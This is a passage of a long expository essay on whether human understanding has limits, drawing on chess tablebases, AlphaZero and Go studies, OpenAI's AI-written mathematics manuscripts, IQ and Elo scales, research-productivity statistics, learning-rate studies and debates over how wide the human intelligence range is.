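Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn confuses *representational closure*, which means that people could never produce the true theory, with *psychological closure*, which means that they could never grasp it intuitively. McGinn describes how baffling consciousness is, which is at most evidence of psychological closure, and then concludes that people could never produce the true theory.

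Understanding a theory is different from having a true one. Someone can thoroughly understand Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun goes round the Earth, although it is false. People may also have a true theory that never makes intuitive sense to them. Quantum mechanics may be an example. It predicts the electron's magnetism to about one part in a trillion, but physicists still disagree about what it implies about the world.

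This is a good objection to McGinn if closure means that people cannot *state* the true theory. But his definition also includes understanding, and a person can have a correct statement without understanding it. The clerk who runs AlphaZero by hand is in this position. People could have the true theory of consciousness in a library and still be unable to see what it explains. Whether that counts as a human limit depends on what we want from a theory.

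In *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, Vlerick (2014) argues that pessimists wrongly infer a limit on what the mind can do with tools from a limit on what it can do unaided. Telescopes let us see things too distant for the naked eye, and mathematics similarly helps us grasp ideas that we couldn't grasp unaided.

Vlerick and Boudry, working with the physicist Taner Edis, later added metaphors to the list of tools. Students often start by picturing an atom as a tiny solar system, or gravity as a heavy ball on a rubber sheet. Both pictures are wrong in important ways, but they give students something to correct. After enough corrections, students may be able to reason about atoms in ways they could not have learned directly. Metaphors can also make people think they understand when they do not, so researchers need a separate way to measure understanding.

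### Using, checking, following and seeing why

People mean at least four different things when they say someone understands a mathematical result. One simple result is that the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4².

| Achievement | With the odd numbers |
|---|---|
| Using the result | Giving 2,500 as the total of the first 50 odd numbers |
| Checking it | Adding those 50 numbers on a calculator |
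| Following each step of a proof | Agreeing that the next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and that *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)² |
| Seeing why it is true | Noticing that each odd number of dots fits round two sides of a square of dots and makes the next larger square |

Changing the problem is a good test of the last achievement. Someone who has pictured the dots can quickly work out that the first *n* even numbers form a rectangle with sides of *n* and *n* + 1, while someone who has only checked each line of algebra may have to start again.

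Machines can now produce results that people can use and check but may not understand the reasons for. These results test human limits better than the rat example does, because another system has found the answer.

### Endgames solved backwards

An *endgame tablebase* lists every chess position with only a few pieces, along with the best possible result for each. A program builds the list backwards, starting with every checkmate. It then finds every position from which a player can deliver one, followed by the positions in which every legal move allows the opponent to do so. It repeats these steps until it finds no more positions. Any position left over is a draw.

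By 2018, chess tablebases covered every ending with up to seven pieces, including the kings. There are about 424 trillion positions with seven pieces, and a person who looked at one a second would need about 13 million years to see them all. In one position, with a queen and pawn against a rook, bishop and knight, the quickest forced win takes 549 moves. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said of earlier, shorter examples that the moves were beyond comprehension, and that a grandmaster would play them no better than a beginner.

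Anyone can look up a position in a tablebase, and a program can check the tablebase by confirming that each entry agrees with the entries one move away. People can also follow any single step, but nobody can explain what most of the 549 moves are for.

Some of the difficulty goes away with study. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with a queen against Thompson's program, which had a rook and defended perfectly. The position could be won in 31 moves, but Browne failed to win it in the 50 he was allowed. After studying the ending for a few weeks, he tried again from another position and captured the rook on the 50th move. In the 1990s, the grandmaster John Nunn wrote several books of advice for human players based on what he had learned from tablebases.

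As with the coloured numbers, the 549-move win may have a reason that nobody has found, or it may have none. It could depend on a vast number of coincidences about which piece can reach which square in time, in which case there would be no explanation that people are failing to grasp.

### Grandmasters study AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a more promising source of hidden principles, because its neural network has to evaluate positions that weren't in its training. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched this network for ideas that people did not already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

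The researchers began by comparing AlphaZero's preferred line of play with worse lines it had considered. AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers. They searched for simple patterns in these numbers that were consistently stronger or weaker along the preferred line, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.

They then discarded patterns that were useless or already familiar. To test usefulness, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and kept a concept only if this student improved on new examples. To test novelty, they compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from human games and kept concepts that fitted AlphaZero's better. Requiring that the student not already know the concept eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test eliminated 27.1% of those that passed the usefulness tests.

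The four players were all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
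| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The study had no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The puzzles in the second round may also have been easier, though the researchers assigned them at random.

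The players' comments are better evidence that they saw why some of the moves worked. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks a knight with its bishop, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats the bishop. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square. After seeing the solution, he explained that the advanced pawn was a weakness White could attack later. The pawn's advance also makes Black's king less safe, which even allows White to give up the queen in some lines.

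The first version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a concept that one player did not learn, in which AlphaZero was a pawn behind and advanced on the side of the board instead of trying to win the pawn back. The player found the right move in one puzzle before studying the concept, but afterwards rejected a similar plan in another puzzle because it seemed to leave Black with the extra pawn. The players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, so old habits may have got in their way even when they understood the idea.

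The experiment shows that people can learn some things a superhuman program discovered, probably including some new ones. It cannot show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers chose concepts that were easy to teach to another network. They also could not fully describe the concepts, and thought a truly new one might need a new word.

### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had much longer to learn from machines. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, now famous as move 37, that seemed to break with Go tradition. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that the program estimated the chance of a human choosing it at one in 10,000. A year later, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his conclusion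 that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". The program that beat him was not close to that truth either, since its successor soon defeated it 89 games to 11.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people had learned anything by using KataGo, a superhuman program, to compare each of 5.8 million professional Go moves made between 1950 and 2021 with the best alternative. The quality of human play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2016 and 2017.

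Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game. Before these programs appeared, the first new move in a game scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards it scored about 0.09 points lower.

The players must have learned something they could apply to new positions, beyond memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues found improvement even in the roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. Players also got better at answering an opponent who had just departed from the program's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would be no use. However, they may have gained a better feel for good shapes rather than an understanding of why those shapes are good.

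Other evidence suggests that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study in which Korean players who could not use the programs during military service did not improve significantly, while others with access did. It also reports another team's finding that the quality of moves rose by about two percentage points in under two years and then levelled off, and that younger players gained most.

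A plateau after two years could have more ordinary explanations than a structural limit. Players may have learned the easiest lessons first, and a program shows which move is best without explanation. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has reached a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the usual formula, a person at 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. But programs can examine far more positions than people can, so the ratings do not show how much of the gap between people and programs comes from ideas people could never understand.

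Machines can also fail to understand things that people find easy. In 2023 the American amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo. He slowly surrounded a large group of its stones while drawing its moves to other parts of the board, a plan that most human players would notice. Other researchers had used a computer to find this weakness, but Pelrine understood the idea and carried it out without help.

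### Hundreds of proofs at once

Mathematics is a broader test of understanding than games, which are limited by their fixed rules and clear winners. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the results it thought worth publishing into 372 families. An average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

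The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Another manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. It contains a claimed proof that there are no zeros in a region where nobody had previously ruled them out. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

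About 42% of the main results come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If the check succeeds, the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to confirm that the statement matches the question they meant to ask. They also have to judge whether the result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out.

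Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. OpenAI said it found these problems itself, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the majority that Lean has not checked.

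Several experts have found the manuscripts hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. In the blog post *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit of Columbia University calls the release sloppy at every level and argues that new understanding matters more to mathematics than solving problems.

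These complaints are about the writing, so they are weak evidence that the mathematics is beyond people. Human authors also write proofs that experts cannot follow. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model produced the arguments for the ten results released in August, but people helped prepare the manuscripts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that in October people edited the manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis to make it readable. If editing makes a proof clear to experts, the original problem was poor exposition.

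Experts have also had very little time. The human mathematician Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and specialists took about three years to confirm it. Checking hundreds of results at once will take far longer, because few people know each subject well enough to judge them.

Lean proofs also bear on Dennett's argument about definitions. Lean requires every concept in a proof to be defined using earlier concepts, down to the axioms, so a result that passes the check cannot depend on a concept that is impossible to define in familiar terms. Some definitions could still be too long or too intricate for anyone to think with. One reader of Woit's blog expects mathematics to become more like an experimental science, with many results that humans understand only later, if ever.

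### Telling labour from incomprehension

None of these cases shows that people cannot understand something another mind understands. The table gives a rough judgement of how far people have got with each.

| Machine result | Use it | Check it | Follow each step | See why it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-piece chess endings | Yes | Yes, by program | Any single step | In some endings |
| AlphaZero's concepts | Sometimes, after study | Partly, by playing on | Along short lines of play | Some of them |
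| New moves in Go | Yes | Partly, by program | Along short lines of play | Partly |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | Where the result is correct | Mostly not yet | Difficult in many cases | Too early to say |

The gaps in the last column could all come from a lack of time, memory or clear explanations. They could also come from results that have no simpler reason behind them. A structural limit on human understanding would produce the same gaps, so these cases do not rule one out.

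An experiment to separate these possibilities would need a rule compact enough that size was not the obstacle, and one that a small program could learn and apply to new cases. People would get years of practice, the best teachers available and as much paper as they wanted, and some would start in childhood. As with the rat, the important measure would be how well they did on new cases compared with the best shortcut that ignores the rule.

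If people's scores kept rising with practice, or jumped when they could write down the intermediate steps, the difficulty would be a resource limit. If the limit were structural, people would level off at the shortcut's score even with extra time and notes, while other learners with no more speed or memory would master the rule, explain it to one another and adapt it when the problem changed. Deutsch could still blame the teaching, but that explanation would become less convincing if the same lessons worked for many different kinds of learner and never for people.

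Schut and colleagues already used part of this design when they tested their lessons on another network before trying them on people. Their players saw only four worked examples of each concept. A good first test would be to give players hundreds of examples of the five concepts on which nobody improved.

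## How far apart are the most and least able people?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves could understand many of them, but most people would have been unable to follow them after a move or two. How much people differ in ability depends on the scale used, and IQ, the most familiar scale, cannot measure the size of the difference.

### Why 140 is not twice 70

An IQ score shows how a person ranks among people of the same age. Test makers give the test to a large sample and convert the results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. About 2% of people then score below 70 and about 0.4% score above 140.

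Someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because neither scale has a zero that means "none". If psychologists had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, instead of 100 and 15, the same two people would score 767 and 300, a ratio of more than two and a half. Some tests do use a different standard deviation, 16, according to *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients*, a review of research on a metabolic disorder. A person who scores 130 on a test with the usual standard deviation would score 132 on one of those tests for the same rank.

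IQ was originally a ratio of ages. As *Developmental and Cognitive Characteristics of “High-Level Potentialities” (Highly Gifted) Children* recounts, the German psychologist William Stern divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical 14-year-old scored 140, and one who performed like a typical seven-year-old scored 70. The first score is twice the second, but nobody knows whether a typical 14-year-old has twice the ability of a typical seven-year-old. The formula also fails for adults, because it would give a score of 200 to a 40-year-old who reasons like a typical 80-year-old, and that person is not a genius.

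Other scales have units that mean something outside the test, though each has its own weakness:

| Scale | What it tells us | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | How much faster one person is | Leaves out people who never finish |
| Items solved | How much more one person gets done | Depends on how hard the items are |
| Chance of winning | Who beats whom, and how often | Depends on the rules of the contest |
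| Output | How much each person produces | Also reflects luck, resources and colleagues |

### Wechsler's ratios

David Wechsler, who later designed the best-known intelligence tests, tried to measure the whole human range with ratios. Wechsler (1935) began by admitting that the gap between Einstein and an average person looks "well nigh limitless", and then asked whether it really is. He collected about 90 sets of measurements, some of the body and some of skills. For each one he imagined 1,000 people in order and divided the higher of the 2nd and 999th results by the lower. William Stephenson's review of the book, also called *The Range of Human Capacities* (1936), lists some of the results:

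| Measurement | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| A hard learning test | 3.81 |

Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than they think. He had once suggested that the ratio of the most able to the least able never exceeds 2.718, the mathematical constant *e*, but the ratio on his own learning test was higher.

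Some of these ratios mean very little because their scales have no true zero. Body temperatures of 36°C and 37.5°C have a ratio of 1.04, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit have a ratio of 1.03. The ratio for IQ has the same problem. Height, weight and time have true zeros, so their ratios are meaningful.

Stephenson accepted the physical figures but doubted the mental ones. At University College London, about 400 applicants a year took a two-hour intelligence test with a time limit on each question. Scores at Wechsler's two points were 50 and 400, a ratio of eight, and Stephenson thought a wider range of people could raise the ratio into the hundreds. The objection is strong because a test maker can produce almost any ratio by changing the questions. With easy questions, the weakest person might get 50 right and the strongest 100, but with hard ones the weakest might get none, and then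 there is no ratio. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* mentions a year in which a third of the entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, scored zero while someone scored 100.

Wechsler's method also leaves out the people who prompted his question. About eight million people alive today, or one in 1,000, would rank above his upper point on any given measurement.

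### A beginner against a champion

Chess ratings use the chance of winning, so they avoid the problem of choosing questions. The system is named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If *D* is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, then

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten.

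| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 200 | About 1 in 4 |
| 400 | 1 in 11 |
| 800 | 1 in 101 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 100,001 |

AI Impacts puts a chess beginner's Elo rating at around 800 and a world champion's at around 2,800. Under the Elo formula, a gap of 2,000 gives the champion odds of 10^(2,000/400), or 100,000 to 1, so the beginner can expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. Nobody has checked this directly, and playing that many games would take about 55 years at five a day. The figure comes from a chain of players, in which the beginner sometimes beats a slightly better player, who sometimes beats a better one still. The formula assumes that the odds multiply along the chain.

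The gap between the two players' ratings is enormous, but it doesn't measure how different their brains are. One reason is that a rating has no true zero. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every predicted result unchanged, so the ratings don't show that the champion is three and a half times as good as the beginner.

A contest can also turn a small advantage into a large one. The tennis player Roger Federer said in a 2024 speech that he had won almost 80% of his singles matches but only 54% of the points. If each point were a separate contest, winning 54% would correspond to an Elo gap of 28 over his typical opponent. Winning 80% of matches corresponds to a gap of 241, even though the players' skill is the same in both calculations. A chess game also adds up the effects of dozens of moves, and one serious mistake can decide it, so a player who is only a little more reliable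 on each move may win nearly every game.

Magnus Carlsen started as a beginner and reached his peak rating of 2,882 in 2014, after years of study and thousands of games. Part of the gap between him and an 800-rated player therefore comes from his training.

### A few people write most of the papers

Some of the largest differences between people are in how much they produce. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, counted the publications of research staff and found that some produced papers at least 50 times as fast as others. He noted that people differ far less in running a mile or speaking. Shockley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, later became notorious for promoting eugenics. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, describes a typical laboratory from Shockley's data, in which more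 than a third of the staff published nothing in four years and a very small group wrote a large share of the papers.

Shockley suggested that a researcher has to clear a series of hurdles to publish a paper. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a post on the blog Dynamic Ecology, lists eight: finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, writing adequately, learning from criticism, deciding to submit the paper, and persisting with revisions. If a researcher's output is proportional to the chance of clearing all eight, the chances of clearing each one multiply. A researcher who is 50% better than average at every hurdle then produces about 26 times the average output (1.5⁸), while one who is hopeless at a single hurdle produces almost nothing, however good they are at the rest.

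In this model, output can vary far more than any single ability, so Wechsler's small ratios could fit with Shockley's large ones. Suppose the 2nd and 999th people on each hurdle differ by a factor of 2.25, which is typical of Wechsler's figures for skills. If people ranked the same on all eight abilities, the 2nd and 999th people in output would differ by a factor of 2.25⁸, or about 660. If the abilities were unrelated, hardly anyone would be near the top in all of them. Assuming that each ability follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the factor would then be only about ten. A modest average correlation of 0.27 between the abilities would raise it to about 50.

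But luck and reputation can create the same pattern among people of equal ability. Suppose two scientists start with one paper each, and each new paper goes to one of them with a probability proportional to how many they already have, perhaps because published scientists attract grants and students. In the long run, there is a one in five chance that one of them will have at least nine times as many papers as the other. Several readers of the Dynamic Ecology post raised this possibility. Others pointed out that colleagues can make up for each other's weaknesses, so someone who writes badly can still publish a lot by working with someone who writes well. It is therefore impossible to tell from publication counts alone how much of the gap comes from ability.

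### Does performance follow a power law?

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, argued that extreme differences in output are normal in many kinds of work. They assembled 198 samples covering 633,263 people, including researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and tested whether a bell curve or a *power law* fitted each sample better. In a bell curve, most people are near the average and extreme results are very rare. In a power law, doubling the level of output always divides the number of people who reach it by the same amount. For instance, if 1,000 people have written at least five papers and 250 have written at least ten, then about 62 have written at least 20.

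Their largest study covered 490,185 researchers who had published in a top-five journal in one of 54 academic fields. The power law fitted the data better than the bell curve in every field. Its average error score was about 24,000, compared with over 44 trillion for the bell curve.

However, the sample included only researchers who had published at least one paper in a top journal, and they averaged fewer than two. Nobody could be far below the average, so the results had to be lopsided and the bell curve was bound to fit poorly. Its poor fit also doesn't prove a power law, because other curves are lopsided too, including the one that Shockley's multiplication produces.

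Other psychologists replied that the shape of the curve depends on the measure. Federer won 20 Grand Slam singles titles while most professionals never win one, so a count of titles gives an extremely lopsided curve. A count of points won would put the same players closer together. Similarly, according to the Dynamic Ecology post, a laboratory's best researcher may produce ten times as much as the average one but is likely to earn only 50 to 100% more.

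O'Boyle and Aguinis sensibly left out supervisors' ratings, because companies often tell supervisors to make their ratings fit a bell curve. But as a result, their samples mostly come from fields in which one person's work can reach an unlimited audience or win a rare prize. In jobs like bus driving, differences in skill can have little effect on output, because even the most talented driver can drive only one bus at a time.

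### The 28-to-1 programmer

The most quoted figure about unequal ability concerns computer programmers. In a 1968 study, Harold Sackman, W. J. Erikson and E. E. Grant gave 12 experienced programmers the same tasks. The slowest took 170 hours to debug one program and the fastest took six, a ratio of 28 to 1. The study helped spread the idea that the best programmers are at least ten times as productive as the worst.

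The researchers had set out to compare two ways of using a computer. Some participants worked at a terminal that responded immediately, while others handed in their programs and waited for the results. They also used different programming languages. The ratio therefore includes differences in equipment as well as skill. It also compares only the best and worst results, so one person's bad week could change it. In 1999 the computer scientist Lutz Prechelt analysed data from many later experiments and found that the slower half of a group typically took about twice as long as the faster half.

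AI Impacts describes the tenfold difference as debated, which seems fair. If the two halves of a group differ twofold, its extremes could differ by much more. Time on a set task also doesn't measure part of what makes programmers valuable, such as choosing a design that saves everyone else months of work.

### How much does practice explain?

Chess ratings, publication counts and Wechsler's ratios all measure what people can do now. In *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity* (Genetics and Human Agency), the psychologist Eric Turkheimer objects to Wechsler calling this "capacity". The capacity of a car's boot is how many suitcases it could hold, not how many are in it. To find out how much people *could* do, researchers have to separate ability from training.

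The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that expert performance comes mainly from *deliberate practice*, which means working on one's weaknesses with exercises designed for the purpose. In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies of practice, with about 11,000 participants. They calculated how much of the variation in performance went with differences in the amount of practice:

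| Field | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Games | 26% |
| Music | 21% |
| Sports | 18% |
| Education | 4% |
| Professions | Less than 1% |

A share of 26% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, so practice and performance are clearly related in games. But most of the variation remains unexplained. That part includes talent, but also the quality of practice, the age at which people started, and errors in the data, since people are bad at remembering how many hours they practised ten years ago.

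Ericsson and Kyle Harwell replied in 2019 that many of these studies had counted activities that were not deliberate practice, such as playing in a group without a teacher's guidance. When they kept only the studies that met their definition and corrected for unreliable measurement, the share rose to 61%. Readers should be cautious about this figure, because the correction is large and estimates what perfect data would have shown.

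The same year, Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated Ericsson's best-known study, which compared violinists of different standards. By the age of 20, the least accomplished group had practised for about 6,000 hours, while the good and the best violinists had each averaged about 11,000. Practice time therefore did not explain why the best violinists were better than the good ones.

Chess provides a similar result when measured in hours of practice, a scale with a true zero. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli surveyed Argentine players in 2007 and found that one had become a master after about 3,000 hours of practice, while another had needed more than 23,000, nearly eight times as many. Some players had practised for even longer without becoming masters.

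### Different starts, similar speeds

In 2023 Ken Koedinger and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reported that students learn at fairly similar rates, which seems to conflict with one person needing eight times as much practice as another. They studied 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students, from primary school to university, who were using educational software for mathematics, science and languages. The software recorded every attempt, so nobody had to remember how much they had practised.

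Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, explain the method. For each student and skill, the model draws a straight line:

Log-odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

The *log-odds* is the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The typical learning rate was 0.09 log-odds per attempt, so each attempt raised the odds of a correct answer by about 9%. A student who began with a 65% chance of being right would reach about 67% after one attempt.

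| Students compared | Attempts needed to reach 80% correct |
|---|---|
| Low starting level (25th percentile) | About 13 |
| High starting level (75th percentile) | About 4 |
| Slow learning rate (25th percentile) | About 8 |
| Fast learning rate (75th percentile) | About 7 |

Koedinger told The Hechinger Report that students start and finish in different places but make progress "at the same rates". The article presented this as a sign of hope that "anyone can learn anything they want" with well-designed exercises.

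Other studies have found the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali found it among more than 15,000 users of a mathematics program in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*. All three work for Carnegie Learning, which sells the program. In a general chemistry course described in *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, the middle half of the students started between 54% and 69% correct, and their learning curves were nearly parallel.

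The gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the learning rates was 0.018, which is small in absolute terms but a fifth of the typical rate. If the rates follow a bell curve with that spread, a student at Wechsler's upper point would learn about two and a half times as fast as one at his lower point. Wechsler found about the same ratio for card sorting. The true ratio for learning could be higher, because the model pulls each student's estimated rate towards the average when there is little data on that student.

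A more serious problem is that the result depends on which attempts the model includes. Lee and colleagues repeated Koedinger's analysis on 26 of the 27 original datasets and got almost the same figures. They then kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. In the 20 datasets where this comparison was possible, the estimated spread in starting levels barely changed, but the spread in learning rates typically more than doubled. The average learning rate also rose, but by much less.

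One likely reason is that learning slows down. Suppose one student masters a skill in three attempts and another in ten, and both then do 90 more. A straight line fitted to all their attempts is nearly flat for both, so they seem to have learned at similar rates. A line fitted to the first ten would show a clear difference. Many programs also move students on as soon as they have mastered a skill, so the fastest learners supply the least data. Lee and colleagues did not try to determine which explanation is right.

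They also fitted the model separately to short and long runs of practice in nine datasets. In all nine, learning rates varied more in the short runs. In one set of college language exercises, the standard deviation of the rates in short runs (0.104) was nearly as large as the average rate (0.109), which implies that some students hardly improved. The studies that confirmed Koedinger's result with the same kind of model may share this weakness.

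Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, points out another gap in the method. Students usually get some instruction before they start practising. If one student then gets 80% right on the first problem and another gets 40%, the model treats the whole difference as a difference in starting level, but the first student may have learned more from the same lesson.

Students differ greatly in what they know when practice begins, and Lee and colleagues' results don't contradict that finding. The claim that students learn at nearly the same rate is much less certain.

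### What would a shared learning rate mean?

If people did learn at similar rates, the ability to learn would look more like something all humans share than a gift that only some have. Differences in achievement would mostly reflect how early people started, how good their teaching was and how long they kept going. Intelligence tests could easily miss an ability that everyone shares, because the g factor depends on differences between people.

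Some kinds of learning may be this uniform. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* describes four experiments on a task in which people get better at a sequence of movements without deliberately studying it. Everyone improved, and nobody was consistently better at learning than anyone else. The same participants differed reliably in working memory and processing speed, so the experiments could detect differences between people. This evidence doesn't depend on Koedinger's model, though it covers a very simple kind of learning.

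The differences in working memory matter because some ideas require keeping several relationships in mind at once. Educational software mostly avoids this demand by dividing a subject into small skills and giving immediate feedback on each. Students could learn those skills at similar rates and still differ greatly in how easily they combine them. They could also stop improving at different levels, which a straight line cannot show. Chess players who need 3,000 or 23,000 hours to become masters are learning much more than how to add two fractions, usually with less guidance.

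Learning an idea from a teacher is also much easier than thinking of it first. Very few people came up with the simple ideas of Newton or Einstein, so Stephenson's belief that vast numbers could have done so seems doubtful. But many more people can understand those ideas once someone has explained them. Physics students now learn the basics of special relativity in a few weeks, while Einstein puzzled over the problem for about ten years before solving it in 1905. The gap between Einstein and these students is huge if the test is discovering the theory, but much smaller if it is following the argument and applying it to a new problem.

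## Is the human range narrow or wide compared with other minds and machines?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the gaps in intelligence between Einstein, an ordinary physics student and someone who struggled at school are tiny compared with the distances between people, other animals and the machines that might one day exist. If he is right, an AI that matches the least able person might overtake the most able soon afterwards. Machines took decades to go from matching the weakest people to overtaking the strongest in chess and Go, but they have recently done so much faster in programming and mathematics.

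### From the village idiot to Einstein

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky writes that in everyday life people picture intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He draws a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, the last two almost side by side. The line continues to the right towards minds that nobody has built.

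Yudkowsky's reason is that human brains share a design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he thinks only minor genetic "engine tweaks" might separate them. Sharing these parts proves little, because a mouse has versions of all three too. DNA is better evidence, since two people typically differ at about 0.1% of its letters, compared with 1.2% for a person and a chimpanzee.

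The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), writing that a dumb person and a clever one have "nearly indistinguishable minds" on a less parochial view (quoted on organism.earth). The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had already disagreed in 2006. When Yudkowsky showed his diagram at a conference that year, Hofstadter said that Einstein should be far off to the right.

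The essay does not say how long machines would take to get from one point to the next, but many readers took it to imply a sudden jump. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs about AI, illustrates this reading in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on January 1, 2040, and Einstein's level the next day. Alexander had found this convincing until he saw how long machines had actually taken.

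### Decades in chess and Go

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, replied that people's performance varies widely even though their brains are alike. The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile, though their bodies have nearly the same design. People's paintings range from work that is hard to tell from a photograph to work that is arguably hard to tell from a monkey's.

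AI Impacts also estimated how long machines took to pass from low to high human performance. Its first estimates were about 40 years for chess and 25 for Go, but it raised both after further research. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives 49 years, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives more than 30. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (AI Impacts, 2020) covers a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time, and AI Impacts (2020) lists similar estimates for draughts and for recognising pictures.

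| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) | Above the highest human rating (2006) | 49 |
| Go | Beginner (before 1987) | Best human player (2017) | More than 30 |
| Draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner (1998) | High professional | About 21 |
| Recognising pictures | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

The early dates are rough. For chess, AI Impacts relied on a graph by Hans Moravec that gives no sources. Early Go programs rarely entered human tournaments, so they had no ratings, and the estimates come from informed guesses. The end date for chess is later than 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because winning one match did not prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

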